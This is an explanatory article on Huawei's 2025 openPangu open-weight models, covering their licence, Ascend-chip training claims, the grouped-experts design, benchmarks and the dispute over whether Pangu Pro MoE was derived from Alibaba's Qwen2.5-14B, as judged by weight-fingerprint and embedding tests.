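# openPangu: Huawei's 2025 open-weight release of Pangu models trained on Ascend chips

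## What Huawei released in 2025, and the background

openPangu is the label under which Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, publishes language models for anyone to download. The series goes back to 30 June 2025, when Huawei announced that it was opening two of its Pangu models: one with 7 billion parameters, and a larger one called Pangu Pro MoE with 72 billion. With them came code for running large models on Ascend, Huawei's own family of AI processors. Huawei says it trained the models on Ascend too, and not on the Nvidia chips that most of the industry relies on and that the United States restricts for Chinese buyers. Plenty of Chinese firms were publishing good models by then. The claim about hardware was the unusual part.

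### What came out, and when

According to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*, Huawei first posted the weights (trained parameters) of Pangu Pro MoE and basic inference code (which runs the trained model) on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. The smaller model was to follow "soon". Some reports, including Zhang's (2025) *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, count the Ascend inference technology as a third product.

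The 7-billion-parameter model came out over the summer as openPangu-Embedded-7B. Its exact release date is hard to pin down. A hosting company's page, Featherless AI's *openPangu-Embedded-7B* (2025), gives 21 August 2025 for a copy that a group called FreedomIntelligence had uploaded, so Huawei must have published the original by then. (The page also names FreedomIntelligence as the developer, which is a mistake.)

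For Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei released the weights, sample code and checksums for verifying the download. The technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* by Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), had already appeared in May. Huawei did not release the training data. The model card, the page that accompanies the files, gives only the size of the data, and its Chinese and English versions use different units. The Chinese card, Huawei's *盘古 Pro MoE*, has "15T", which in this field means 15 trillion tokens. The English card, Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE*, has "15TB", which would mean terabytes and is probably a slip.

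People outside Huawei could run the model on suitable hardware and examine its weights, but they could not repeat the training. The weights also don't record which chips were used to compute them, so readers had to rely on Huawei's account of the hardware.

### Pangu, Pangu 5.5 and openPangu

The names are confusing. Pangu is the name of the whole model family, which Huawei launched in 2021. The family includes models for computer vision and scientific computing as well as language, as zhangxinyue (2025) wrote for the business site TMTPost.

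Pangu 5.5 is a commercial generation of that family. Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, presented it at the company's developer conference on 20 June 2025, ten days before the open release. Alsop (2025), in *Huawei Cloud introduces Pangu Models 5.5*, describes a product line for industrial customers, with examples from agriculture, manufacturing and research. Wikipedia's *Huawei PanGu* says it has 718 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the larger model Huawei released openly. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that firms tend to hold back their leading models and open older or lighter ones, as Huawei did.

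openPangu is the label for the open models. Wikipedia applies it to the June release, but Huawei's card for that release has plain "Pangu Pro MoE" and a "Pangu Model License Agreement". The new label came with the 7-billion-parameter model, and Huawei has used it since, up to the 505-billion-parameter openPangu-2.0-Pro that Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI Drops Weights and Code* (2026) covers.

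Huawei's later model *openPangu-R-72B-2512* is easy to mistake for Pangu Pro MoE. Despite its name, it has 74 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token, and Huawei says it was trained on 24 trillion tokens. Its internal layout also differs from Pangu Pro MoE's, so test results for one model are not evidence about the other.

### How such models work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pangu Pro MoE has a vocabulary of 153,376 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses numbers called parameters, which are set during training. A program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

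The parameters sit in layers, 48 of them in Pangu Pro MoE, and each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It uses four attention matrices: query, key, value and output, or Q, K, V and O. Suppose that x is the list of numbers that represents one token inside the model. Then:

- The layer multiplies x by the first three matrices to get a query xQ, a key xK and a value xV.
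- It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one.
- It uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values, and multiplies the average by O to put it back into the form the rest of the layer needs.

The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own.

In a dense model, such as the 7-billion-parameter one, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Pangu Pro MoE has 4 shared experts that always run and 64 others, of which 8 run for each token, so only about 16 billion of the model's 72 billion parameters are active per token.

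Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need any of them. All 72 billion parameters therefore have to be loaded, and at two bytes each, the precision of the published weights, they fill about 144 gigabytes. For this reason, the vLLM Ascend guide *Multi-NPU (Pangu Pro MoE)* spreads the model over several of Huawei's processors, called NPUs (neural processing units). The vLLM Ascend project adapts the popular vLLM inference software to Huawei's hardware.

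Training a model from scratch means starting from random parameters, which is more expensive than upcycling an existing model. In upcycling, a developer takes a smaller trained model, usually a dense one, uses copies of its feed-forward networks as the initial experts, keeps the attention matrices, adds a router and trains the result further. This is legitimate if the old model's licence allows it and the developer is open about it, but the resulting model is much weaker evidence of what the hardware can do, because part of the learning took place elsewhere. Within days of the June release, an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) reported the allegation and Huawei's denial.

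### The licence

Huawei's models are more accurately described as "open-weight" than "open-source", the term most news reports used. A company that releases open weights publishes the trained parameters under terms it chooses, but usually does not release the training data.

Huawei licenses Pangu Pro MoE under its own Pangu Model License Agreement, and the later models under an openPangu Model License Agreement, version 1.0. It describes the first licence on the model card as "intended to be used permissively" and repeats the phrase for the later models. In the listing data for the 7-billion-parameter model, Huawei gives the licence type as "other" rather than a standard licence.

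The otherwise permissive licence seems to exclude the European Union. In buyucu's July 2025 Hacker News thread, *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*, one commenter wrote that the licence bans use and installation in the EU. Others debated the reasons for the ban, but nobody disputed that it existed. Forum comments are weak evidence of what a licence says, but such a clause would not be unusual. Tencent's licence for its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Meta has withheld rights to its multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026).

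The EU's AI Act, which some commenters blamed, seems the most likely reason that Huawei does not license the model in the EU. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a month after the release, and a company that licenses nobody in the EU can argue that it has not put its model on the market there.

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, lets anyone, anywhere, use, change, redistribute and sell the material for any purpose, and it also grants patent rights. People who redistribute the material must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in August 2025. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate against groups of people, and it argues that Meta's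 Llama licences do not meet its definition. A licence that excludes the EU would not meet it either, even if its other terms were generous.

The ban's practical effect is less clear. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* points out that such licences are fairly weak as contracts, because a licensor can enforce them only after someone has broken them. Volunteers soon copied Pangu Pro MoE to Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. A hobbyist in Berlin could download it there, though a European company with a legal department probably would not.

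### Why a chip maker gives models away

Training the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE was expensive, but giving away its weights makes commercial sense for Huawei because it can help sell Ascend chips. A processor is only as useful as the software that runs on it, and Nvidia's lead owes a lot to CUDA, the programming layer that AI developers have built on for well over a decade. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, which China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) describes as a bridge between AI frameworks and Ascend chips. Customers considering a move from Nvidia will want to know whether a serious model runs well on Ascend, and Pangu Pro MoE gives them an example.

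Huawei's sample code loads the model onto an NPU and needs CANN and a version of the PyTorch framework adapted to NPUs. Weights are only numbers, so a programmer can get them running on Nvidia chips with some effort, but the code Huawei provides is written for Ascend servers.

Huawei states its aim in *Welcome to openPangu*, the project's introduction, which invites partners to help build a "more prosperous, open, and win-win Ascend ecosystem". On 5 August 2025 the company promised to open CANN, its Mind series of application kits and the openPangu models by the end of the year. CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit*, which reported the pledge, also said that Huawei had shipped more than 300 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, large clusters of Ascend processors, to over 20 customers in 2025. Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* grants royalty-free but revocable rights,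 and its definitions include a special category of "Huawei AI Processors".

Huawei also faced competition from other Chinese companies. DeepSeek, a startup, had released its R1 model in January 2025 and claimed to match the leading American systems at much lower cost and with far less computing power (Bômont and Rühlig, *Challenging US dominance*, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen models were becoming a default choice for researchers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) later found that among research papers relying on a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen, about half of all those that chose an open-weight family, while 1.9% used Google's Gemma. Baidu, the search company, openly released its Ernie 4.5 models just before Huawei's announcement.

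By mid-2025, a Chinese company that kept all its models closed was starting to look like an exception, and another capable open model would not attract much notice. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* questions whether the ways of earning money from open weights will last. Huawei has less reason to worry about this than a company that only makes models, since it can recover the cost by selling servers. Its models only need to be good enough to show that Ascend chips are workable for training and running models, even if they don't beat Qwen.

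### The export controls up to mid-2025

Huawei's interest in showing that it can train models on its own Ascend chips goes back to US trade restrictions. In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce placed Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a licence to provide it with American technology. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei using American tools or software. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had produced its most advanced processors.

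Those measures concerned one company, but on 7 October 2022 the department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment to all of China. Accounts sometimes merge the two stages. Analysys Mason's *Huawei’s ambitions for GenAI go beyond China, and beyond telecoms*, for instance, says the United States has blocked chip-making technology to China since 2019. The distinction matters because the 2022 rules both helped and hurt Huawei. They gave Chinese AI developers, who could no longer buy Nvidia's best processors, a reason to consider Ascend, but also made Ascend chips harder to produce and improve by cutting Chinese factories off from the best machines.

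On 13 May 2025 the department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors risked breaking American export rules. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on American equipment, without the required licence. The department first announced that the warning applied to use "anywhere in the world", but it soon dropped those words.

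Huawei released the Pangu models as open weights seven weeks later. The guidance did not cover the weights, which a developer in Brazil or Malaysia could download and run on other hardware. But the accompanying code was written for Ascend, and a company outside China that liked the models now had to get legal advice before buying the chips.

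## Huawei's account: models designed for and trained on its own chips

Huawei's case rests mainly on the technical report for Pangu Pro MoE, in which Tang and colleagues describe a model they designed for Ascend hardware from the start. Much of the design addresses a problem that MoE models have when their experts are spread across several chips.

### Why ordinary routing wastes chips

In ordinary routing, the router scores every expert for a token and picks the K highest-scoring ones, regardless of which chips they are on. Tang and colleagues give an example with 24 experts on four devices. A token needs eight experts, and one device has four of them while another has none of them. The layer's output isn't ready until the busiest device finishes, so the others are idle part of the time.

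To measure this, Tang and colleagues define an imbalance score. For a batch of tokens, they count the expert computations on each device, subtract the smallest count from the largest, and divide by the number of tokens. A score of zero means every device does the same number of computations. They then simulated ordinary routing with 64 experts on eight devices, choosing eight experts at random for each token, and found that almost every batch of 16 tokens was unbalanced.

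### Mixture of Grouped Experts

Huawei's solution is a variant of MoE called Mixture of Grouped Experts (MoGE), which restricts the router's choice. Before training, the developers divide the N experts into M equal groups, normally one per device. For each token, the layer then works as follows:

1. The router computes a raw score for every expert, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.
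2. Within each group, the router keeps the K' experts with the highest scores, where K' = K/M, and sets the other scores to zero.
3. The chosen experts process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, each weighted by its score, and includes the output of the shared experts.

Each token therefore requires exactly K' expert computations on each device. A batch of B tokens requires B × K' computations per device, so the imbalance score is zero regardless of what the router has learned.

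In Pangu Pro MoE, the 64 routed experts form eight groups of eight, and one expert per group runs for each token. Ordinary routing would rarely produce such an even spread by chance. Of the roughly 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64, only 8^8, or about 16.8 million, take one from each group, so a random choice would do so about 0.4% of the time.

Grouping alone doesn't stop the router from sending nearly all of a group's tokens to one expert. Tang and colleagues discourage this by adding a penalty, called an auxiliary loss, to the model's prediction error during training. For each expert, they multiply its share of the tokens by its average softmax score, then add up the products and scale the total by a constant. The total is high when the experts receiving the most tokens also have the highest scores, so reducing it pushes the router to send more tokens to the others. They found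 that the penalty worked better when calculated with scores from all 64 experts than when calculated separately for each group.

The drawback of MoGE is a less flexible router. If the two best experts for a token are in the same group, the router has to drop one and run a weaker expert from another group. The softmax limits the effect on the output by giving an expert with a low score little weight, but the chip still does that expert's full computation.

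Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, also object that experts in different groups learn from similar mixtures of tokens and may end up doing the same job. They were proposing a rival method, but the concern is reasonable. Tang and colleagues found that experts from different groups seldom ran for the same token, and they took this as a sign of low redundancy. This is weak evidence because, with one of eight experts running in each group, any such pair would run together on only about one token in 64 even if the router chose at random. Training the same model with and without groups would be a better test, but Tang and colleagues report no such comparison.

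One group per device is also a simplification. In training, Huawei split the experts over only two sets of devices, with four groups on each. A random choice of eight experts would divide evenly between two sets about 29% of the time, so there was less imbalance to remove. Tang and colleagues report that MoGE reduced the gap in running time between devices by over 50%. Some gap remained, presumably because equal numbers of computations can still take unequal time.

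Huawei may since have moved away from grouping experts. The model card for openPangu-R-72B-2512, a later model of similar size, describes a router that picks 8 of 80 experts and balances the load by adjusting a bias for each expert, but it doesn't mention groups.

### Choosing the model's dimensions

Tang and colleagues also based the model's dimensions on the hardware. They considered designs with 60 to 80 billion parameters, 40 to 64 layers, 32 to 64 routed experts, and a hidden size (the number of values used to represent each token) between 4,096 and 8,192. They first ruled out designs that would strain a single server's memory bandwidth or slow its responses. They then drew up a shortlist from experience and tested it in a simulator of two Ascend inference products, the 300I Duo and the 800I A2.

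The simulator accounted for each chip's arithmetic speed, memory and connections to other chips. It estimated how many tokens per second each design could produce within a limit of 100 milliseconds per token on the 300I Duo, or 50 on the 800I A2. With a larger hidden size, the chips exchange more data each time they communicate, and with more layers they communicate more often, so the best design depends on the connections between chips.

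The winning design had 48 layers and a hidden size of 5,120. Its 40 attention heads ("query heads") share 8 sets of keys and values, which saves memory because the chip has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has the same number of layers, hidden size and number of attention heads, which is relevant to the dispute over the origins of Huawei's model. Each expert has only about 20.6 million parameters, but each layer has 68 experts, including the shared ones, so experts account for about 67 billion parameters, most of the model's total.

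This procedure selected for speed in use, which helps explain why the model runs well on Ascend. But this kind of simulator can't predict how well a design will learn.

### The training run

Tang and colleagues say they trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend NPUs, in servers of the type 800T A2. The model card's figure is 15 trillion, so either one number is wrong or the two count different things. The training had three phases:

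- **General, 9.6 trillion tokens.** The data included web pages, books, code and material from industry, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens.
- **Reasoning, 3 trillion tokens.** Huawei raised the share of science, mathematics and code and added synthetic worked solutions to hard problems. The sequences grew to about 32,000 tokens to make room for long chains of reasoning.
- **Annealing, 0.4 trillion tokens.** Huawei gave priority to the data it rated highest for quality and difficulty, with about a fifth in the style of instructions, and reduced the size of the parameter adjustments almost to zero.

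After pre-training, Huawei fine-tuned the model on example answers, with three reasoning examples for every non-reasoning one. It finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Programs checked the mathematics and code where possible, and other language models judged the rest.

Tang and colleagues don't say how long the run took, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore 6 × 16.5 billion × 13 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Each NPU can perform at most 256 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real training runs reach only part of this peak because chips also spend time moving data and waiting for each other. If the chips averaged 40% of peak, 4,000 NPUs would have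 needed about 36 days.

The 40% is an assumption, because Tang and colleagues say only that their optimisations raised utilisation by 35% relative to an undisclosed baseline. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives an absolute figure for a larger Huawei model, 30.0% on about 6,000 NPUs. Later that month 赵 (2025), in *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*, reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that Huawei had raised utilisation from 30% to 41% on a cluster of about 10,000. At 30%, the Pangu Pro MoE run would have taken about 48 days. Either length is manageable for a company with a cluster of this size, so the account is physically plausible, though the arithmetic doesn't confirm that the run took place.

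### Benchmark results and speed

Huawei compared the finished model with several open-weight models of the time. The closest competitor was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. These are some of the scores from the May 2025 report:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 82.6 | 78.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.7 | 68.2 |
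| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 59.6 | 62.6 |

Pangu Pro MoE scored higher than Qwen3-32B on 10 of the 17 benchmarks and lower on 7, and several of the gaps are tiny. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, for example, so a lead of 2.8 points is less than one question. Tang and colleagues write that their model outperforms Qwen3-32B, but "about level" would be a fairer description. Pangu Pro MoE did worse on programming and better on tests of broad knowledge, perhaps because its 72 billion parameters can store more facts.

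Huawei ran these tests itself, but there was some outside support for the results. 赵 reported that the model tied for first in China among models under 100 billion parameters in the May 2025 ranking by SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation project. All these scores are outdated by the standards of late 2026. Huawei reports that openPangu-R-72B-2512, which has slightly fewer active parameters, scored 81.3 on AIME 2025.

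The speed results are more relevant to the hardware. On the Ascend 800I A2, with weights and activations compressed to 8 bits, Pangu Pro MoE produced 1,148 tokens per second per card when serving hundreds of requests at once. A 32-billion-parameter dense model produced 973, and a 72-billion-parameter one produced 583. Huawei doesn't name either dense model. It also reports 1,528 for Pangu Pro MoE under favourable conditions, using a technique that predicts several tokens at a time.

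An 18% lead over the 32-billion-parameter model is modest for a model that uses half as many parameters per token. Tang and colleagues found that moving weights accounted for only 29% of the delay, and the rest came mostly from stored keys and values, computation and communication. The comparison may also slightly overstate Pangu's advantage. Huawei allowed about 100 milliseconds per token, and Pangu took 99 while the 32-billion-parameter model took 86, so the latter could probably have handled more requests. With a single request, the 32-billion-parameter model was a little faster than Pangu, at 16.3 milliseconds per token against 18.4.

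Pangu's advantage was larger in reading a prompt, where it processed 42% more tokens per second than the 32-billion-parameter model. Both of the other models were dense, so the figures don't show how much of the benefit came from grouped experts rather than from MoE in general. They also don't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia, because all the models ran on Ascend.

### The 7-billion-parameter model

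*Pangu Embedded* (2025), Huawei's technical report on the smaller model, describes a dense model for "edge" devices, which have limited computing power and run models locally. The model's main feature is a choice between two modes. In slow mode, it writes out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, while in fast mode it answers directly or after a few short steps.

Huawei built the slow mode first, by distillation. A stronger "teacher" model, which the report doesn't name, wrote solutions to a large set of problems, and the small model learned to imitate them. To select the problems, Huawei had the small model attempt each one several times and recorded how often it failed. Huawei favoured problems with a failure rate slightly below one half, reasoning that a model learns little from problems it can already solve or ones far beyond its ability. After each round of training, Huawei merged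 the new parameters with the old ones to limit forgetting, and measured the failure rates again. Over three rounds, the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 50.4 to 57.3.

Huawei then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 1,024 Ascend NPUs, with another 256 for a reference copy. This kind of training is hard to run efficiently because some answers are several times longer than others, so chips that finish early have to wait. Huawei let parts of the process run a few steps ahead of the rest, which it says cut idle time by about 30%.

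To add the fast mode, Huawei trained the model on short answers while continuing to train it on long ones. Mixing the two from the start gave worse results in both modes. Users could switch modes with an instruction, and Huawei also trained a version that selected the mode automatically. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that version cut the average answer from 2,721 tokens to 325, while accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.4%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it shortened answers by just 11%.

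In the report, the model scored 81.9 on AIME 2024 and 67.1 on LiveCodeBench in slow mode, against 79.4 and 61.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Both scores are also higher than the 79.2 and 59.6 that Huawei reported the same month for Pangu Pro MoE, a model ten times the size.

The weights Huawei published that summer scored lower. Huawei's model card for openPangu-Embedded-7B gives 71.6 on AIME 2024 and 54.0 on LiveCodeBench, below the scores of both Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen3-8B. Huawei may have released a different version or changed the test conditions. The card is the better guide to the model people can download.

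According to the model card, Huawei trained this model from scratch on Ascend chips, using about 19 trillion tokens. Huawei says it also trained the successor, *openPangu-R-7B-2512*, from scratch on Ascend, using about 30 trillion tokens.

### Was Pangu Pro MoE the first?

In July 2025, Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied that one of its Pangu models had copied an Alibaba model. In its response, the lab called Pangu Pro MoE the first large-scale model built entirely on Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

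Huawei's own publications contradict this. *PanGu-α* (April 2021) describes a family of Chinese language models, the largest with 200 billion parameters, and reports that Huawei trained them on a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910 processors. *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025) describes a large dense model on Ascend. The 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE followed in May, and 赵 reported that Huawei had trained it entirely on Ascend. Tang and colleagues cite both Pangu Ultra models as earlier work and reuse some of the training methods.

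According to Bloomberg Law, the lab made a narrower claim, that the model was the first "of its kind" trained on Ascend. That could well be true if "its kind" means models with grouped experts, since Huawei introduced that design, but it would be a minor distinction.

The earlier models help Huawei's case more than being first would have. A company that had already trained models of 200 and 718 billion parameters on Ascend could plausibly train one of 72 billion, and would have had less need to start from a competitor's weights. Open Source For You reported in August 2026 that Huawei says it pre-trained a later model, the 505-billion-parameter openPangu-2.0-Pro, entirely on Ascend 910B chips.

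## The case that Pangu Pro MoE was built from Alibaba's Qwen, and the replies

On 4 July 2025, four days after Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from September 2024, building on Qwen's weights and presenting the result as its own work.

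### The HonestAGI fingerprint

Their main evidence is a weight fingerprint, a statistic that researchers compute from a model's weights to find out whether it descends from another model. It takes three steps:

1. For each layer, compute the standard deviation of the numbers in each of the four attention matrices (Q, K, V and O). This measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. A model with 48 layers yields four sequences of 48 values.
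2. Normalise each sequence by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. This removes differences in overall size and leaves a curve that shows in which layers the weights are more or less spread out.
3. Correlate each curve with the matching curve from the other model. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve by interpolation.

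The idea is that further training changes individual weights but mostly preserves the pattern across layers. Shuffling the rows or columns of a matrix doesn't affect the result, because the standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of the values.

Yoon and colleagues found correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. When they compared twelve models with one another, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

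The paper also tested the method on models with known parents, including Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama-3.1-70B and two reasoning models that outside developers had made from Qwen2.5-7B. The closest parallel to Pangu Pro MoE was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by upcycling a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. In each case, the curves of parent and descendant stayed very similar.

The feed-forward network curves for Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were again very similar, while those for Qwen2.5-14B and another Alibaba model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed substantially. Since two Alibaba models can differ this much, the similarity between models from rival companies seems harder to explain.

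### Copyright notices and an anonymous letter

Critics also pointed to the code that Huawei had published with the model, which contained copyright notices naming Alibaba's Qwen team.

Soon afterwards, someone claiming to work on Pangu posted an anonymous letter on GitHub, alleging that colleagues had retrained Qwen models and passed them off as Huawei's own. The letter is unverified, and because it appeared after the HonestAGI paper, it can't count as independent confirmation of the paper's findings. However, the writer says Huawei did train a dense Pangu model with 135 billion parameters from scratch on Ascend.

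### Huawei's denial

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab responded on 5 July, denying that Pangu Pro MoE came from incremental training on another manufacturer's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code from other projects and said it had followed the licences. The statement didn't address the correlations. According to The Star, Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The lab admitted reusing code but denied reusing weights. Many developers adapt published code for a standard design and then train their own weights from random numbers. The copyright notices, which Apache 2.0 requires, are therefore weak evidence of copied weights.

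Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could legally have upcycled it if it met the licence's conditions. Yoon and colleagues write of "copyright violation", but if they are right about the weights, the legal breach would be a failure of attribution. The more serious problem would be that Huawei gave a false account of how it made the model and offered that account as evidence of what its chips can do.

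### What the matching shapes show

The two models have the same basic dimensions, except in the feed-forward part:

| | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Hidden size | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Query heads | 40 | 40 |
| Key and value heads | 8 | 8 |
| Feed-forward part of each layer | 68 experts of about 20.6 million parameters | One network of about 212 million parameters |
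| Vocabulary | 153,376 tokens | 151,665 tokens |

Matching dimensions would have let Huawei copy the attention matrices without resizing them, which makes the accusation feasible but not likely, because these dimensions are common. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B have the same hidden size and numbers of heads, though they have 64 and 40 layers respectively. Tang and colleagues say they chose the dimensions that performed best in a simulation of Ascend hardware.

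The size of Pangu's experts complicates the accusation. Each is only about a tenth the size of Qwen's feed-forward network, so Huawei couldn't have used full copies of that network as experts. To build them from Qwen, it would have had to cut the network into pieces or select parts of it, which is feasible. Alibaba did something similar when it made Qwen1.5-MoE.

### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

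The HonestAGI comparison had few controls. Apart from Pangu, nearly all the models were from the Qwen and Llama families, so the range of 0.3 to 0.7 is weak evidence about models from other developers. Correlations within the Qwen family ran from 0.4 to 0.9, which suggests that similar training methods can produce quite similar curves even in models that don't share weights. The comparison of feed-forward networks had only one control pair. For the models with known parents, Yoon and colleagues judged the curves by eye and gave no correlations to compare with 0.927.

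The 48 points behind each correlation are also not independent, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layers will correlate strongly whatever their origin.

The paper has other weaknesses. It gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, although Huawei's own documents contain the same discrepancy. Several references look wrong, and three have preprint numbers with consecutive endings, which suggests a language model may have invented them. The paper claims that core contributors at Huawei were "probably aware of their misconduct" but offers no evidence of what anyone knew. It lists six names and an Outlook address but no institution, and reporters could not establish who was behind the group.

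In *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for tracing the origins of models, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write that the group's GitHub repository was later taken down and that no neutral party could repeat the calculations. The second point seems too strong, because the group's paper contains the formulas and Huawei's weights were public. The group's anonymity and the missing repository therefore matter less than they would if the claim rested on private data.

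Later tests of the method have had mixed results. In a 2026 revision of Zhang's *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (2025), Zhang and Goldstein report that the method was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, a benchmark for identifying models that derive from known originals. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), Chen, Shang and Liu applied the method to 27 pairs of models from different developers and 10 pairs from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. It scored a random same-series pair higher than a random different-developer pair only 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

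Five of the 27 pairs of unrelated models scored above Pangu's 0.927. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B scored 0.931, for example, and Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored 0.956. This would be very damaging to HonestAGI's case if the two sets of scores were on the same scale, but they may not be. Chen and colleagues say the scores in one of their charts are normalised to run from 0 to 1. If they did this in the usual way, by adding one to each correlation and halving the result, Pangu's 0.927 would become 0.964, higher than any of the 27. The median unrelated pair would then have an original correlation of about 0.55, which fits HonestAGI's range better than the 0.77 in Chen and colleagues' table.

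Every pair of a base model and its fine-tuned version scored at least 0.997, well above all the unrelated pairs. Pangu scored lower on either scale. But those fine-tuned models had received little further training compared with the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reports for Pangu, so Pangu could be expected to score lower even if it was derived from Qwen. A score of 0.927 is grounds for suspicion, but on its own it can't distinguish a heavily retrained copy from an independent model with a similar design.

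### Zhang's test of the embeddings

Two academic groups have since applied different tests to the same weights. Zhang, at Tsinghua University, began with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. Each list has 5,120 numbers in both Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B.

The order of these positions is arbitrary. If two models start from different random weights, there is no reason for position 17 in one to do the same job as position 17, or any other single position, in the other. If one model descends from the other, each position should have a counterpart, even if someone has shuffled them. The test looks for such counterparts:

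1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B share 101,486.
2. Calculate the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings of those tokens into the other's. The result is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, U.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of positions that is closest to this rotation, and add up the 5,120 entries of U that belong to the pairs. The total, c, would be 5,120 for a perfect match.

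For unrelated models, Zhang assumes that U is a random rotation. The probability of a total of at least c is then at most roughly n! × exp(−c²/2), where n is 5,120. The factor n! is the number of possible pairings, and it corrects for having picked the best one. Zhang declares two models related only if the probability is below 2 × 10⁻²³, which by this formula takes a total of about 280.

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had a total of 3,862, or 75% of the maximum. The resulting p-value is 10 to the power of −3,222,373, but this figure can't be taken literally because it assumes perfectly random rotations and unlimited numerical precision. Zhang warns that numerical errors could halve the total in an unlucky case, though half of 3,862 would still be almost seven times the threshold.

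Zhang also found similarities in the attention matrices and in Pangu's shared experts. The test can't show which of two models is older, but Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE. Zhang concluded that Huawei's model reuses Qwen's weights.

Zhang's controls are better suited to the dispute than HonestAGI's. Zhang found no significant relationship between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have similar designs but come from different companies. Zhang also trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. The test linked models with the same starting weights even when their data differed, but not models that shared only their data. This matters because Huawei and Alibaba probably trained on much of the same public text.

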